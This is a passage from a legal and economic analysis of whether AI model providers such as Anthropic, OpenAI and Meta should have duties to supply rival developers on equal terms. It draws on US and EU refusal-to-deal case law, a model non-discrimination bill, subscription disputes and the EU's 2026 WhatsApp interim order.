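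Almost any duty to serve would let a provider drop a customer who breaks the contract, so a provider could write its own exception to the duty by forbidding competing products in the contract. Suppose a company builds an accounting tool on Claude, and two years later Anthropic launches one too. Under a literal reading of the clause, the customer is now in breach even though it has changed nothing. A workable duty would have to specify which contract terms can justify refusing service.

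The case for banning distillation is much stronger than the case for banning rival applications. A customer that pays for a few million answers and trains on them may acquire abilities that cost the provider far more to develop. But the ban also means that a developer such as Harvey that wants to train its own model, and so depend less on its supplier, can't freely use the answers it has paid for. A narrower clause might forbid training a general-purpose rival on those answers but allow a developer to train a small model for its own product. Providers would object that they can't easily check which one a customer is doing.

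### What American law would require

American companies are generally free to choose their customers. The Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *Colgate* in 1919, as long as companies did not use it to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main law against monopolisation, therefore prohibits refusals to deal only in narrow circumstances.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket. The larger company then demanded that Highlands accept a smaller share of the revenue, ended the ticket when Highlands refused, and wouldn't sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger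 company, which had given up ticket sales and customer goodwill without a convincing business reason.

In *Trinko* (2004) the Court placed that decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had a statutory duty to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a customer of AT&T, one of those rivals, complained that Verizon had shared it badly. The Court dismissed the antitrust claim, reasoning that Verizon had never chosen to sell these services to rivals, so stopping or delaying them was not evidence of its motives. Lower courts have since read the exception narrowly. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), a federal appeals court required proof that the company had ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, that its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice profit now for larger profits from excluding competitors, and that it still sold the product to similar customers.

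Windsurf's claim would probably fail at the first step, because Section 2 requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. American courts usually look for a market share well above half, often two-thirds or more. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of models in mid-2025.

If Anthropic had been a monopolist, some of the facts would have helped Windsurf. Anthropic had sold to it voluntarily, continued to sell to other coding tools, and turned down an offer to pay for the full capacity, which resembles Highlands' attempt to buy tickets at the retail price. But it would have been difficult to prove that Anthropic gave up revenue by cutting Windsurf off. An empty seat on a ski lift earns nothing, whereas during a shortage Anthropic could sell the computing capacity Windsurf had used to another customer. Even without a shortage, a court might accept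 that not wanting to strengthen a rival's product is an ordinary business reason.

A published policy against serving competitors may be legally safer for the provider than cutting off a single competitor. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington found nothing unlawful in Facebook's general policy of refusing API access to competing apps. The judge left open whether withdrawing access from particular apps was unlawful, but those withdrawals were too old to support the order the government wanted.

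### What European law would require

EU law also starts with market power, since Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty applies only to dominant companies. A dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition, and Davies (2025) explains in *Innovation or Infringement?* that the distortion may occur in a market other than the one it dominates. A company that dominates the market for AI models could therefore face a case for distorting competition in coding tools.

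Anthropic's 32% share in 2025 would make dominance unlikely, because EU courts rarely find dominance below 40%. They presume it at 50%, absent exceptional circumstances. Anthropic's position may have changed since then, as Menlo's latest estimate is that it has 55% of business spending on model APIs. That would be enough for the presumption if a court treated this spending as the relevant market and Anthropic's European share were similar. Neither condition is safe to assume, because Menlo surveys American buyers and other estimates rank the providers differently.

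The classic test for when a dominant company may refuse to supply a competitor comes from *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned an indispensable service. The newspaper could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if these worked less well. It would also have had to show that a second delivery network wasn't viable even for a newspaper as large as its rival.

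Windsurf couldn't meet this test. It had other models and a limited supply of Claude through other companies, and it stayed in business. It would also be hard to argue that nobody else could build a model like Claude, since OpenAI and Google were selling their own models.

The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 makes the result less certain. Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to connect an app from the energy company Enel X that helped drivers find and book charging points, citing security and the work of creating a template for such apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court of Justice held that access doesn't have to be indispensable when a dominant company has developed a platform so that other businesses can use it too. A refusal can then be abusive if access would make the other company's product more attractive to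 consumers and the refusal can harm competition, even if the rival stays in the market.

Applied to a dominant Anthropic, the test would go as follows:

1. **Anthropic built the platform for others as well as itself.** It sells API access to outside developers, so this condition looks easy to meet. Anthropic could reply that Windsurf was buying an input, whereas Enel X wanted two products to work together.
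2. **Access made Windsurf more attractive.** The users who left over the loss of Claude are good evidence of this.
3. **The cutoff could harm competition.** This is harder to show. Windsurf was one of several independent tools, and the others kept their access. A court would want to know whether the cutoff strengthened Claude Code or discouraged other developers.
4. **Anthropic had no objective justification.** The Court accepts a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. If the company merely has to do some work first, it must do it within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. Anthropic had been serving Windsurf until that week, so technical impossibility is implausible.

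The shortage remains Anthropic's best defence. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut deliveries to an occasional customer more sharply than to its regular ones, and the Court of Justice later ruled that this was not an abuse. But Windsurf was a regular customer, and a proportionate cut for every coding tool would be easier to defend than a near-total cut for one. Unwillingness to sell to a company that OpenAI might buy would be a weak justification, because the law is meant to limit how dominant firms protect their position against rivals.

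A dominant provider that repeated the Windsurf cutoff would run a real legal risk in Europe and a small one in the United States. A provider that isn't dominant is largely free to do it in both places. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services don't help customers whom a provider drops, because they protect only those who choose to leave.

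### Whether forced dealing discourages investment

The main objection to a duty to serve appears in *Trinko* itself. If a company has to share what it builds, it has less reason to build it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. Courts would also have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. If Anthropic had to give OpenAI access to Claude, it would also be improving OpenAI's product, and OpenAI might learn from Claude's answers how to improve its own models.

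Supporters reply that the provider is paid for every request and had already chosen to sell. This answers much of the objection. Verizon's rivals wanted services Verizon had never offered voluntarily, while Windsurf wanted to keep buying something Anthropic sold to thousands of developers. A court could start from the old contract price or from what similar customers pay. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in Android Auto, reserving the strict *Bronner* test for assets a company developed only for its own business.

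Payment for the request doesn't cover everything the provider gives up, so the reply is incomplete. In the earlier example of a tool with no other model to use, the provider earned $150 more by cutting the tool off than by serving it. A duty to serve takes away that $150, some of which might have paid for the next model. But the provider earns this extra profit by excluding a tool that those customers had preferred. Developers invest too, and they have less reason to spend years on a product if their supplier can withdraw its main input in five days.

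The size of the loss depends on the details of the duty. A provider that sets its own prices can recover much of the $150 by charging more, so a rule that also capped its prices would cost it more. If the duty binds only providers that have opened their models to outsiders, a company might respond by keeping its best model for its own products. Customers would then lose access to that model, and a rule about cutoffs couldn't restore it. A duty to give notice and a valid reason creates less of this risk than a duty to supply every future model indefinitely.

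The xAI case shows that distillation by a competitor is a real danger, but the danger depends on what the customer does with the model's answers, which a contract can restrict. A reported merger is weak evidence that a customer will distill the model. A rule could let a provider reconsider supplying a customer once a rival has bought it, as OpenAI's contract with Cursor did.

### Whether several good models make a duty unnecessary

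If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models good enough for coding, a tool that loses one can use another. The Cursor dispute supports this. Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext. OpenAI later returned with a wider offer, and no regulator had to order either company to supply anything.

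Cursor was in an unusually strong position, however. It belonged to a company that could pay $60 billion for it, owned a huge stock of chips and made its own models. Anthropic also had a partnership with SpaceX. Windsurf had none of these advantages, and its users didn't treat the available models as equivalent. A small developer might also find that every likely replacement comes from a competitor, since all three leading providers sell coding tools. Even without an agreement among them, each could decide that a particular customer isn't worth serving.

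Because developers can choose among several comparable models, there is no good case for a permanent duty on every provider to supply competitors, at least while developers can switch at reasonable cost. There is still a case for a transition period, because a developer needs time to buy capacity elsewhere and adapt its product. Eleven weeks might be enough, but five days plainly wasn't for Windsurf. The argument for a full duty is stronger when one model is clearly better for the customer's work or when no other supplier has room. It is stronger still on a platform with no close substitute, such as WhatsApp, from which Meta excluded rival assistants.

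## Equal terms on price, speed and model version

A coding tool that keeps its access to Claude can still lose its users if it pays more than Claude Code does, waits longer for answers or gets each new model later. A non-discrimination duty addresses these disadvantages, and the model bill at the end of Ramzanali and Rajan's paper sets one out for AI models. The bill takes its central phrase from American telephone law.

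### What counts as unjust discrimination

Section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 202) prohibits "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by telephone companies in charges, practices or services for a "like communication service". It also prohibits them from giving anyone an undue advantage or disadvantage. Courts applying it ask whether two services are alike, whether the company offers them on different terms, and whether it can justify the difference.

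The section has never required one price for everybody. The neighbouring section, *47 USC 201*, lets companies charge different rates for day and night messages, or for commercial, press and government messages. Suppose two developers' coding tools send Claude the same number of similar requests each month, and Anthropic charges one developer 20% more. The difference would probably be reasonable if the developer paying less had committed to a year of purchases, but it would be unreasonable if Anthropic's only reason was that the other developer's tool competes with Claude Code.

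Net neutrality rules apply the same idea to broadband. Tim Wu, a law professor, proposed them in 2003 to stop internet providers from favouring some websites and services over others. The latest federal rules, from 2024, brought broadband under section 202 and also banned charging websites for faster delivery. An appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Unlike the 2024 rules, Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal would let model providers charge more for faster service.

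Their bill also changes the telephone test in section 202, comparing "similarly situated customers" rather than services. It doesn't define that phrase. If Cursor and a bank send the same kind of request, they are buying a like service, but they may not be similarly situated. A provider could therefore still argue, as described earlier, that a rival such as Windsurf isn't in the same position as other customers. The bill also leaves out section 202's ban on undue disadvantage. Adding a sentence to say that competing with the provider doesn't make a customer differently situated would remove most of this problem.

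### The model bill, clause by clause

The general rule covers charges, including discounts and free trials. It also covers practices, including access, speed, rate limits, reliability and the model versions a customer can use. Anthropic would have to justify a six-week delay in giving Cursor a new Claude model, just as it would have to justify a higher price.

The next clause extends the rule to customers that the provider owns or invests in, and to customers that invest in the provider. OpenAI couldn't give Harvey faster service than another legal software company merely because OpenAI's startup fund owns part of Harvey. Anthropic couldn't favour Amazon, one of its investors. The clause also covers any "partnership or other affiliation", which could include a large share of a provider's business customers.

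The bill also bans several practices outright, including offering model access in a bundle with a product that customers don't need in order to use the model. This goes further than a ban on tying, because a provider might break it by offering a package even if it also sold every part separately. Read literally, the rule could stop Google from including Gemini in its office software. A ban on requiring customers to buy the second product would address the danger Ramzanali and Rajan describe while still allowing voluntary packages.

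When computing is scarce, the provider may not favour its affiliates in allocating it. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FTC's staff report, which describes a cloud company holding back chips from a startup to serve a large AI partner. But the ban has no exception for reasonable preferences. If Anthropic had a partnership with a hospital group, it couldn't put the hospitals' urgent requests first during a shortage.

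The bill also bans fees for switching to another model or using several at once. This protects tools that send each request to whichever model is cheapest. A provider could try to get the same effect with a discount. If the normal price is $10 and customers who use only Claude pay $8, customers who also use GPT pay 25% more. The bill doesn't make clear whether withholding the discount would count as charging a fee.

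Finally, providers must publish their policies on denying service, quality and priority, and all their prices, including discounts. American telephone companies have had a similar duty to display their charges. A developer that can see a discount given to a competitor can ask for the same one. But the three leading model providers would also see each other's discounts, and a provider has less reason to cut its price for one customer if its competitors can match the cut the next day.

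### Whether a provider counts as its own customer

Ramzanali and Rajan say in the body of their paper that the rule should cover a provider's "own uses" of its model. Their bill covers customers "owned or operated by" the provider but doesn't define "customer", so it's unclear whether it would cover Claude Code, which is a product Anthropic makes rather than a company that buys from Anthropic.

A court could read the clause broadly enough to include Claude Code. It could also decide that a company cannot be its own customer. The bill would then restrict favours to Harvey but not to Claude Code, leaving out the conflict of interest that most concerns application developers. Under that reading, a provider that ran its coding tool through a subsidiary could escape the rule by closing the subsidiary and making the tool in-house.

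Lawmakers could fix this by treating each of the provider's commercial products as a customer. This is fairly simple for speed and model versions. Claude Code's requests would join the same queue as Cursor's, and both tools would get a new model on the same day. Research would need an exception so that Anthropic could test an unfinished model without giving it to Cursor.

Equal pricing is harder to apply because Anthropic doesn't charge itself for Claude Code's use of Claude. Telephone regulators faced a similar problem when telephone companies began selling data processing, and in 1971 they required the companies to do so through separate businesses with their own accounts. A provider could likewise charge its own coding tool the public API price on paper. That would reveal how the provider treats its own product, but it wouldn't prevent a margin squeeze.

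### A margin squeeze at equal prices

In the earlier coding example, the model call uses $2 of computing, the application work costs $3, and the provider sells the finished task for $10. Suppose the provider charges every outside tool $8 for the model call.

| Per task | Provider's own tool | Equally efficient rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the programmer | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the model call | $2 | $8 |
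| Application work | $3 | $3 |
| Profit or loss | $5 profit | $1 loss |

The provider charges every outside tool the same $8, so comparing those charges wouldn't reveal a problem. Yet a rival that does the application work at the same cost as the provider loses $1 on each task. The provider could do the same damage by charging $7 for the model call and cutting its own product's price to $9. The rival would still lose $1, and the provider would still earn $4.

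If the provider's tool also paid $8 on paper, its accounts would show a loss of $1, but the API business would show a profit of $6 on the same task. The company as a whole would still earn $5. To prevent the squeeze, a rule has to require that the provider's own product could cover the price that rivals pay:

highest permitted API price = own product's price − application cost

If a product sells for $10 and its application work costs $3, the limit is $7. The model bill doesn't include this test. It also borrows section 202 but not section 201's requirement that charges be reasonable in themselves, so a high API price that everyone pays wouldn't clearly violate the bill.

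Competition law on margin squeezes differs between the United States and the EU. In *linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected a margin squeeze claim against a supplier that had no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals and wasn't pricing its own product below cost. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a squeeze by a dominant company can be an abuse even if rivals could manage without the input.

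A squeeze doesn't always make sense for the provider. At $8 it would earn $6 on a task sold through a rival, which is more than the $5 it earns on its own sales, so it would prefer that rival to stay in business. It gains from driving the rival out only if it expects a later benefit, such as protection from a tool that might send requests to cheaper models. A squeeze can also result accidentally from a short promotion, so a sensible test would look at prices over many months.

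### Discounts, service tiers and early access

Many common offers could survive the general rule, depending on who can get them and why.

| Offer | Likely result | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price for large volumes | Allowed | Only an affiliate can reach the threshold |
| Cheaper overnight processing | Allowed | Rivals can't use it |
| Faster service at a higher price | Allowed | The provider's own tool gets the speed without paying |
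| Early access for testers | Allowed with neutral entry conditions | The provider leaves out competitors because they compete |
| Free credits for startups | Allowed | Only companies the provider has invested in can get them |
| Private discount for one large customer | Doubtful | The provider doesn't publish it or refuses it to a similar customer |

The volume discount is the hardest of these to judge. One large customer may be cheaper to serve than a hundred small ones, but a provider could also set the threshold just above what its largest rival buys, to exclude that rival. If the discount far exceeds the saving in cost, it starts to look like favouritism.

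ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* recorded in August 2026 that Anthropic's Max subscription, from $100 a month, included early access to advanced features and "priority access during high traffic". The plan treats subscribers alike, since anyone can buy it, but it is meant for Anthropic's own applications, and an outside toolmaker can't use it to give its customers the same priority. If Claude Code counted as a customer, Anthropic would probably have to sell comparable priority through the API.

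### A definition with no minimum size

The bill defines a foundation model much more loosely than the main text of Ramzanali and Rajan's paper. Its definition covers any AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs, without requiring broad training data or adaptability to many tasks. A company that sold online predictions of when lifts will need repair would therefore be a foundation model provider.

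The rule also has no minimum revenue, number of users or market share. Ramzanali and Rajan chose to cover the whole sector rather than require agencies to designate particular platforms. As a result, a ten-person company selling a speech recognition model would have to publish every discount, and it couldn't bundle the model with its own dictation app. Newcomers often win their first customers with special deals, so these restrictions could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition.

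Application developers could become providers too. If Cursor sold access to a model it had trained, it would owe its customers the same duties that Anthropic owed Cursor. If the bill used the paper's narrower definition, it would exempt the lift company but not a startup with a small general-purpose model.

### Using customers' data to copy their products

The bill would ban a provider from using "nonpublic business information" from a customer's application to compete with that application. Ramzanali and Wheeler also want to stop providers from building copycat products with customers' data.

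Suppose requests from an accounting tool double in a month, and most concern one tax form. Anthropic's product team would break the rule if it used those records to design a competing feature, but it could still get the idea from the tool's public website. A report that tax questions have risen by 40% across all customers is a harder case. The figure comes from customers' traffic but doesn't reveal any one company's plans, and the bill doesn't address aggregated data.

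Large companies already worry about this kind of use. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limits its use of Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and Booz Allen has barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir asked Anthropic for a permanent guarantee that it wouldn't keep customers' data. Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they don't train on business customers' data, but they do collect anonymised metadata, such as the timing and volume of requests but not their contents, to improve their products.

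A ban on using data to compete fits this situation better than a ban on keeping data, though the latter would be simpler to state. Anthropic, for example, changed its policy in June 2026 so that it could keep logs from its Fable model for 30 days to guard against attacks. A provider can keep records for security and still deny them to the people who design its products.

The copying accusation closest to what this clause would ban concerned OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out long tasks for a user. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of adding OpenClaw's popular features to its own closed product before shutting out open-source alternatives. OpenClaw's features were public, so copying them wouldn't break the proposed ban unless Anthropic had used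 private traffic data to choose them. Steinberger, who by then worked at OpenAI, isn't reported to have alleged that it did.

### Subscriptions that work in the provider's own tool

Steinberger's complaint was part of a longer dispute over flat-rate subscriptions. A Claude subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee to use Claude Code within limits, while an outside toolmaker pays the API price for every token. The most expensive individual plan cost $200, but a user quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* thought that a month in Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices.

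OpenCode, an open-source rival to Claude Code, let programmers get around this difference by signing in with their Claude subscriptions. It identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic blocked these connections. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said that unauthorised tools caused bugs and unusual traffic that the company couldn't diagnose. Some users thought the real reason was the cost of serving heavy users who paid a flat fee.

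Anthropic lifted the account bans that its filters had wrongly imposed but kept blocking unofficial connections to Claude. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) notes that Anthropic told toolmakers to use the API, and that OpenCode quickly worked with OpenAI to accept ChatGPT subscriptions instead. Google imposed similar restrictions days after Anthropic, according to Garry's List, which strongly opposed both companies' decisions.

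Anthropic's documentation then barred subscription logins in "any other product, tool, or service". Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* reports that the company responded to the resulting anger by saying nothing was changing. Some use of subscriptions in outside tools continued until 5 April, when Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover tools such as OpenClaw. To keep using these tools, subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay API prices, though Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit equal to a month's fee.

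Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason in April, saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of tokens at API prices.

In May Anthropic announced another arrangement. Zed (2026), whose code editor was affected, told its users that from 15 June Anthropic would treat use of outside tools separately from use of its own. Outside use would have drawn on a monthly credit equal to the subscription price and been charged at API rates, according to *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now*. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start, and its notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026)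 said that outside apps still drew on subscribers' ordinary limits.

Practice may have differed from the notice. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from Pi, another coding tool, that outside use was still billed by the token. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now requires outside developers to use API keys and prohibits them from routing requests through customers' subscriptions. But a platform may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let users sign in with their own plans.

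In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, which subscribers can use to build and run their own applications. The $200 individual plan, now called Ultra, includes $200 of credit a month, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. If the estimate of $1,000 a month in Claude Code is right, the credit buys about a fifth as much use. It still narrows the gap, because subscribers get it on top of the plan's usual allowance.

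### Applying equal treatment to the subscriptions

If two programmers on the same $200 plan use the same Claude model, but one works in Claude Code and the other wants to work in OpenCode, the obvious difference between them is the tool. Anthropic would need to show why that matters.

A provider's best reason for denying outside tools equal terms is cost, because a flat fee can depend on most subscribers using much less than their limit. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $200 a month. Nine cost the provider $80 each to serve and the tenth costs $1,000, so the provider collects $2,000, spends $1,720 and keeps $280. If an outside tool attracts one more heavy user in place of a light one, the total cost rises to $2,640 and the provider loses $640.

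This justifies limiting heavy use, but a subscriber who runs Claude Code all night can be just as expensive. The provider could apply the same computing limit to every tool and require efficient caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. Cherny contributed caching improvements to OpenClaw, so at least part of an outside tool's extra cost can come from how its makers built it. A ban that ignores how much computing each tool uses is difficult to defend on cost alone.

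An equal limit could still hurt some subscribers. If outside tools raised average use, the provider might lower the allowance or raise the price for everyone, including light users who didn't want to use those tools. It might also be reasonable for the provider to refuse to support tools that misidentify themselves as Claude Code, provided that tools that identify themselves correctly could get the same terms.

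Anthropic's April policy put users of its own products ahead of subscribers using outside tools during a shortage, which comes close to what the bill's ban on favouring affiliates is meant to prevent. But Anthropic also gave priority to API customers, some of whom sell rival tools. The bill's ban on bundles might forbid the October credits because they combine API access with Anthropic's applications, even though they gave outside tools better terms than before.

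The subscriptions may also create a margin squeeze. OpenCode responded to the January block with its own $200 plan, for which it reportedly buys model access through a business API service. If a customer used $1,000 of tokens at full API prices, OpenCode would lose $800 before its other costs. Its actual profit or loss depends on how much its customers use and what discounts it gets, neither of which is public.

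### Whether equal terms would freeze pricing

Critics of equal treatment can point to how quickly these prices changed. Companies are still learning how to charge for agents, which may make thousands of requests where a person would make a few dozen. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI token budgets for the year. If a provider had to justify every price difference to a regulator, it might try fewer new plans and keep bad ones longer.

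Equal terms can also make discounts more expensive. A 20% discount for a startup that spends $100,000 costs the provider $20,000. If similar customers who together spend $10 million can all claim it, the cost rises to $2 million. The provider may then decide not to offer the discount at all, and everyone would pay full price.

When Anthropic announced its new limits in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex. Programmers benefited from the competition. Under a broad reading of the bill, though, the developer of an independent coding tool who paid for every GPT request could complain that OpenAI's own tool was getting the model free.

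Ramzanali and Rajan answer that their rule would ban only unreasonable discrimination and would still allow different service tiers. This answer is convincing for speed and model versions, because slowing a rival's requests isn't a pricing experiment and doesn't benefit customers. It is less convincing for prices, because a provider can't know in advance which price differences a court will accept.

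A clear exception for short promotions would reduce that uncertainty. For example, the law could allow any offer that lasts less than three months and is open to all new customers, and apply the margin squeeze test only to longer periods. The exception would cover OpenAI's two free months, but a provider that sold its coding tool for less than rivals' model costs year after year would still fail the test.

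## When an access fee amounts to a ban: rival assistants on WhatsApp

In January 2026 Meta removed ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and other general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp in most of the world, leaving only its own, Meta AI. In March it let them back onto WhatsApp in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but charged them for every message. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided in June that this fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, and ordered Meta to let the assistants in for free. The companies behind these assistants wanted to reach people who already used WhatsApp, whereas Windsurf and Cursor were buying a model from the platform's owner.

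### From free access to a fee

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API. An airline can use it to answer customers' questions, and an AI assistant can use it to appear as a contact that people can message. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) draws the following history from the Commission's full decision, published on 20 October 2026. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia joined in April 2023, Copilot and ChatGPT in late 2024, and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for their replies to users.

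On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was AI. Businesses could still use AI for support functions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*. An airline's chatbot could therefore keep answering questions about luggage, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT from WhatsApp.

| Date | Terms for rival assistants in most of the EEA |
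|---|---|
| Before 15 October 2025 | Allowed, with free replies |
| 15 October 2025 | New assistants barred, existing ones allowed until 15 January |
| 15 January 2026 | All barred |
| 11 March 2026 | Allowed for €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country |
| 13 May 2026 | Free for a month, at Meta's own offer |
| 9 June 2026 | Free by order of the Commission |

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February. Meta announced the fee on 4 March, and the Commission sent further objections on 15 April. The free month in May was meant to give the two sides time to negotiate, but the Commission issued its order a few days before the month ended. Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10%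 of its annual turnover.

### Dominant in messaging, accused over assistants

The Commission found that WhatsApp had "at first sight" been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023. PYMNTS, summarising an article by the law firm Steptoe, attributes this dominance to WhatsApp's user base and to network effects, meaning that people stay on the app because their friends and family are there. A finding "at first sight" is provisional, so the Commission still has to prove dominance to the full standard in the main case.

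The Commission identified harm in another market, AI assistants. Meta replied that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, and some evidence supports this. When Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot was leaving WhatsApp, it directed users to Copilot's mobile, web and PC versions. Those alternatives might have defeated the case under the strict *Bronner* test, which requires access to be indispensable.

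The Commission relied instead on the Android Auto judgment, which drops that requirement for a platform built for others to use. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the judgment. In earlier cases where a dominant company stopped supplying a customer, the Commission treated past supply as one fact among several, and in a watch-repair case it held that past supply wasn't enough by itself. In the WhatsApp case, Meta's earlier openness helped determine which test applied.

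This is the most contestable part of the decision. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* predicts that the main case will turn on whether the API is "genuinely indispensable" or just attractive, which would put Meta in a much stronger position. But WhatsApp fits the Android Auto description well. Meta built the API for outside businesses, invited them to use it, and let assistants use it for more than two years.

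### What the fee cost an assistant

At the press conference on the order, EU competition commissioner Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*), but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The published rates allow a rough check of this claim, and include the €0.0572 that Meta charged in Italy (Neowin, *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*).

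| Replies to one user in a month | Lowest EEA rate | Italian rate | Highest EEA rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €1.47 | €1.72 | €3.97 |
| 100 | €4.90 | €5.72 | €13.23 |
| 300 | €14.70 | €17.16 | €39.69 |

A user who gets ten replies a day would cost an assistant's provider at least €14.70 a month in fees. A 300-token reply from Claude Opus 4.8 cost less than one US cent at the list price in July 2026, before any charge for input. Even Meta's lowest rate was about eight times the price of that reply. The provider of a free assistant would lose money on almost every regular user, and its losses would grow as the assistant became more popular.

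The fee also depended on how many messages an assistant used for each answer. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that responds to one prompt with three messages and pays three charges. One long message would have cost a third as much, so the fee penalised assistants that send several short messages, as people do in a chat.

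A large company like OpenAI could have paid these fees for a while and treated the loss as marketing, so the fee may have been less like a ban for OpenAI than for a startup. Marvin von Hagen, whose company makes the assistant Poke, told CDO Magazine that the "vexatious pricing" made it "just as impossible to operate on WhatsApp" as the ban had. His company was one of the complainants, so he isn't a neutral source, but his account is consistent with the arithmetic.

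### Technical strain as a defence

Meta justified the original ban by citing the load that assistants' messages put on its systems, according to Notebookcheck. This is plausible, since an assistant can send a user hundreds of messages a month, while an airline might send five. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected the argument.

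Meta's conduct makes the argument about system load hard to accept. The ban applied to companies offering AI assistants, regardless of how many messages they sent, so it excluded a new assistant with a thousand users but not a retailer with ten million customers. A cap on messages would have dealt with the load more directly. Meta readmitted the assistants in March and dropped the fee in May, which it probably wouldn't have done if its systems couldn't cope. Heavy traffic could still justify a charge that covers its cost.

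### Serious and irreparable harm

The Commission can order interim measures only if there appears at first sight to be an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Losses to one company aren't enough, because a court can award damages for those later. The Commission argued that small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants. Ribera warned that by the end of a long investigation the market "could have tipped", meaning users would have settled on one provider and newcomers could no longer win them over.

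The number of people affected supports this. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. But the argument is weaker for ChatGPT itself. It was the best-known assistant and had its own app, so losing WhatsApp was unlikely to drive it out of the market or let Meta dominate. Lasting harm was more plausible for small assistants such as Poke and Luzia, which few people would look for elsewhere.

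The WhatsApp order is the second of its kind under the current rules, which have applied since 2004, and the first in more than six years. The previous one, against the chipmaker Broadcom, was in 2019. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) correctly called the WhatsApp order the first since 2019, but The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* called it the Commission's first in 17 years. The error probably began with the European Commission's press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), which dates the Broadcom order to 2009. Ribera gave the correct year on the day of the press release.

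An older case is less encouraging for the Commission. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, which sold data on drug sales. According to Steptoe, the court suspended the measures within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm wasn't irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew them.

WhatsApp also falls under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that the Commission may have used ordinary competition law instead because the case was urgent.

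### Italy and Brazil acted first

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp when Meta announced the ban. The authority widened that case in November 2025 and then imposed interim measures, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes. Brazil's authority opened its own case. Both countries secured exemptions from the ban, and according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, one complainant said their speed highlighted the Commission's delays.

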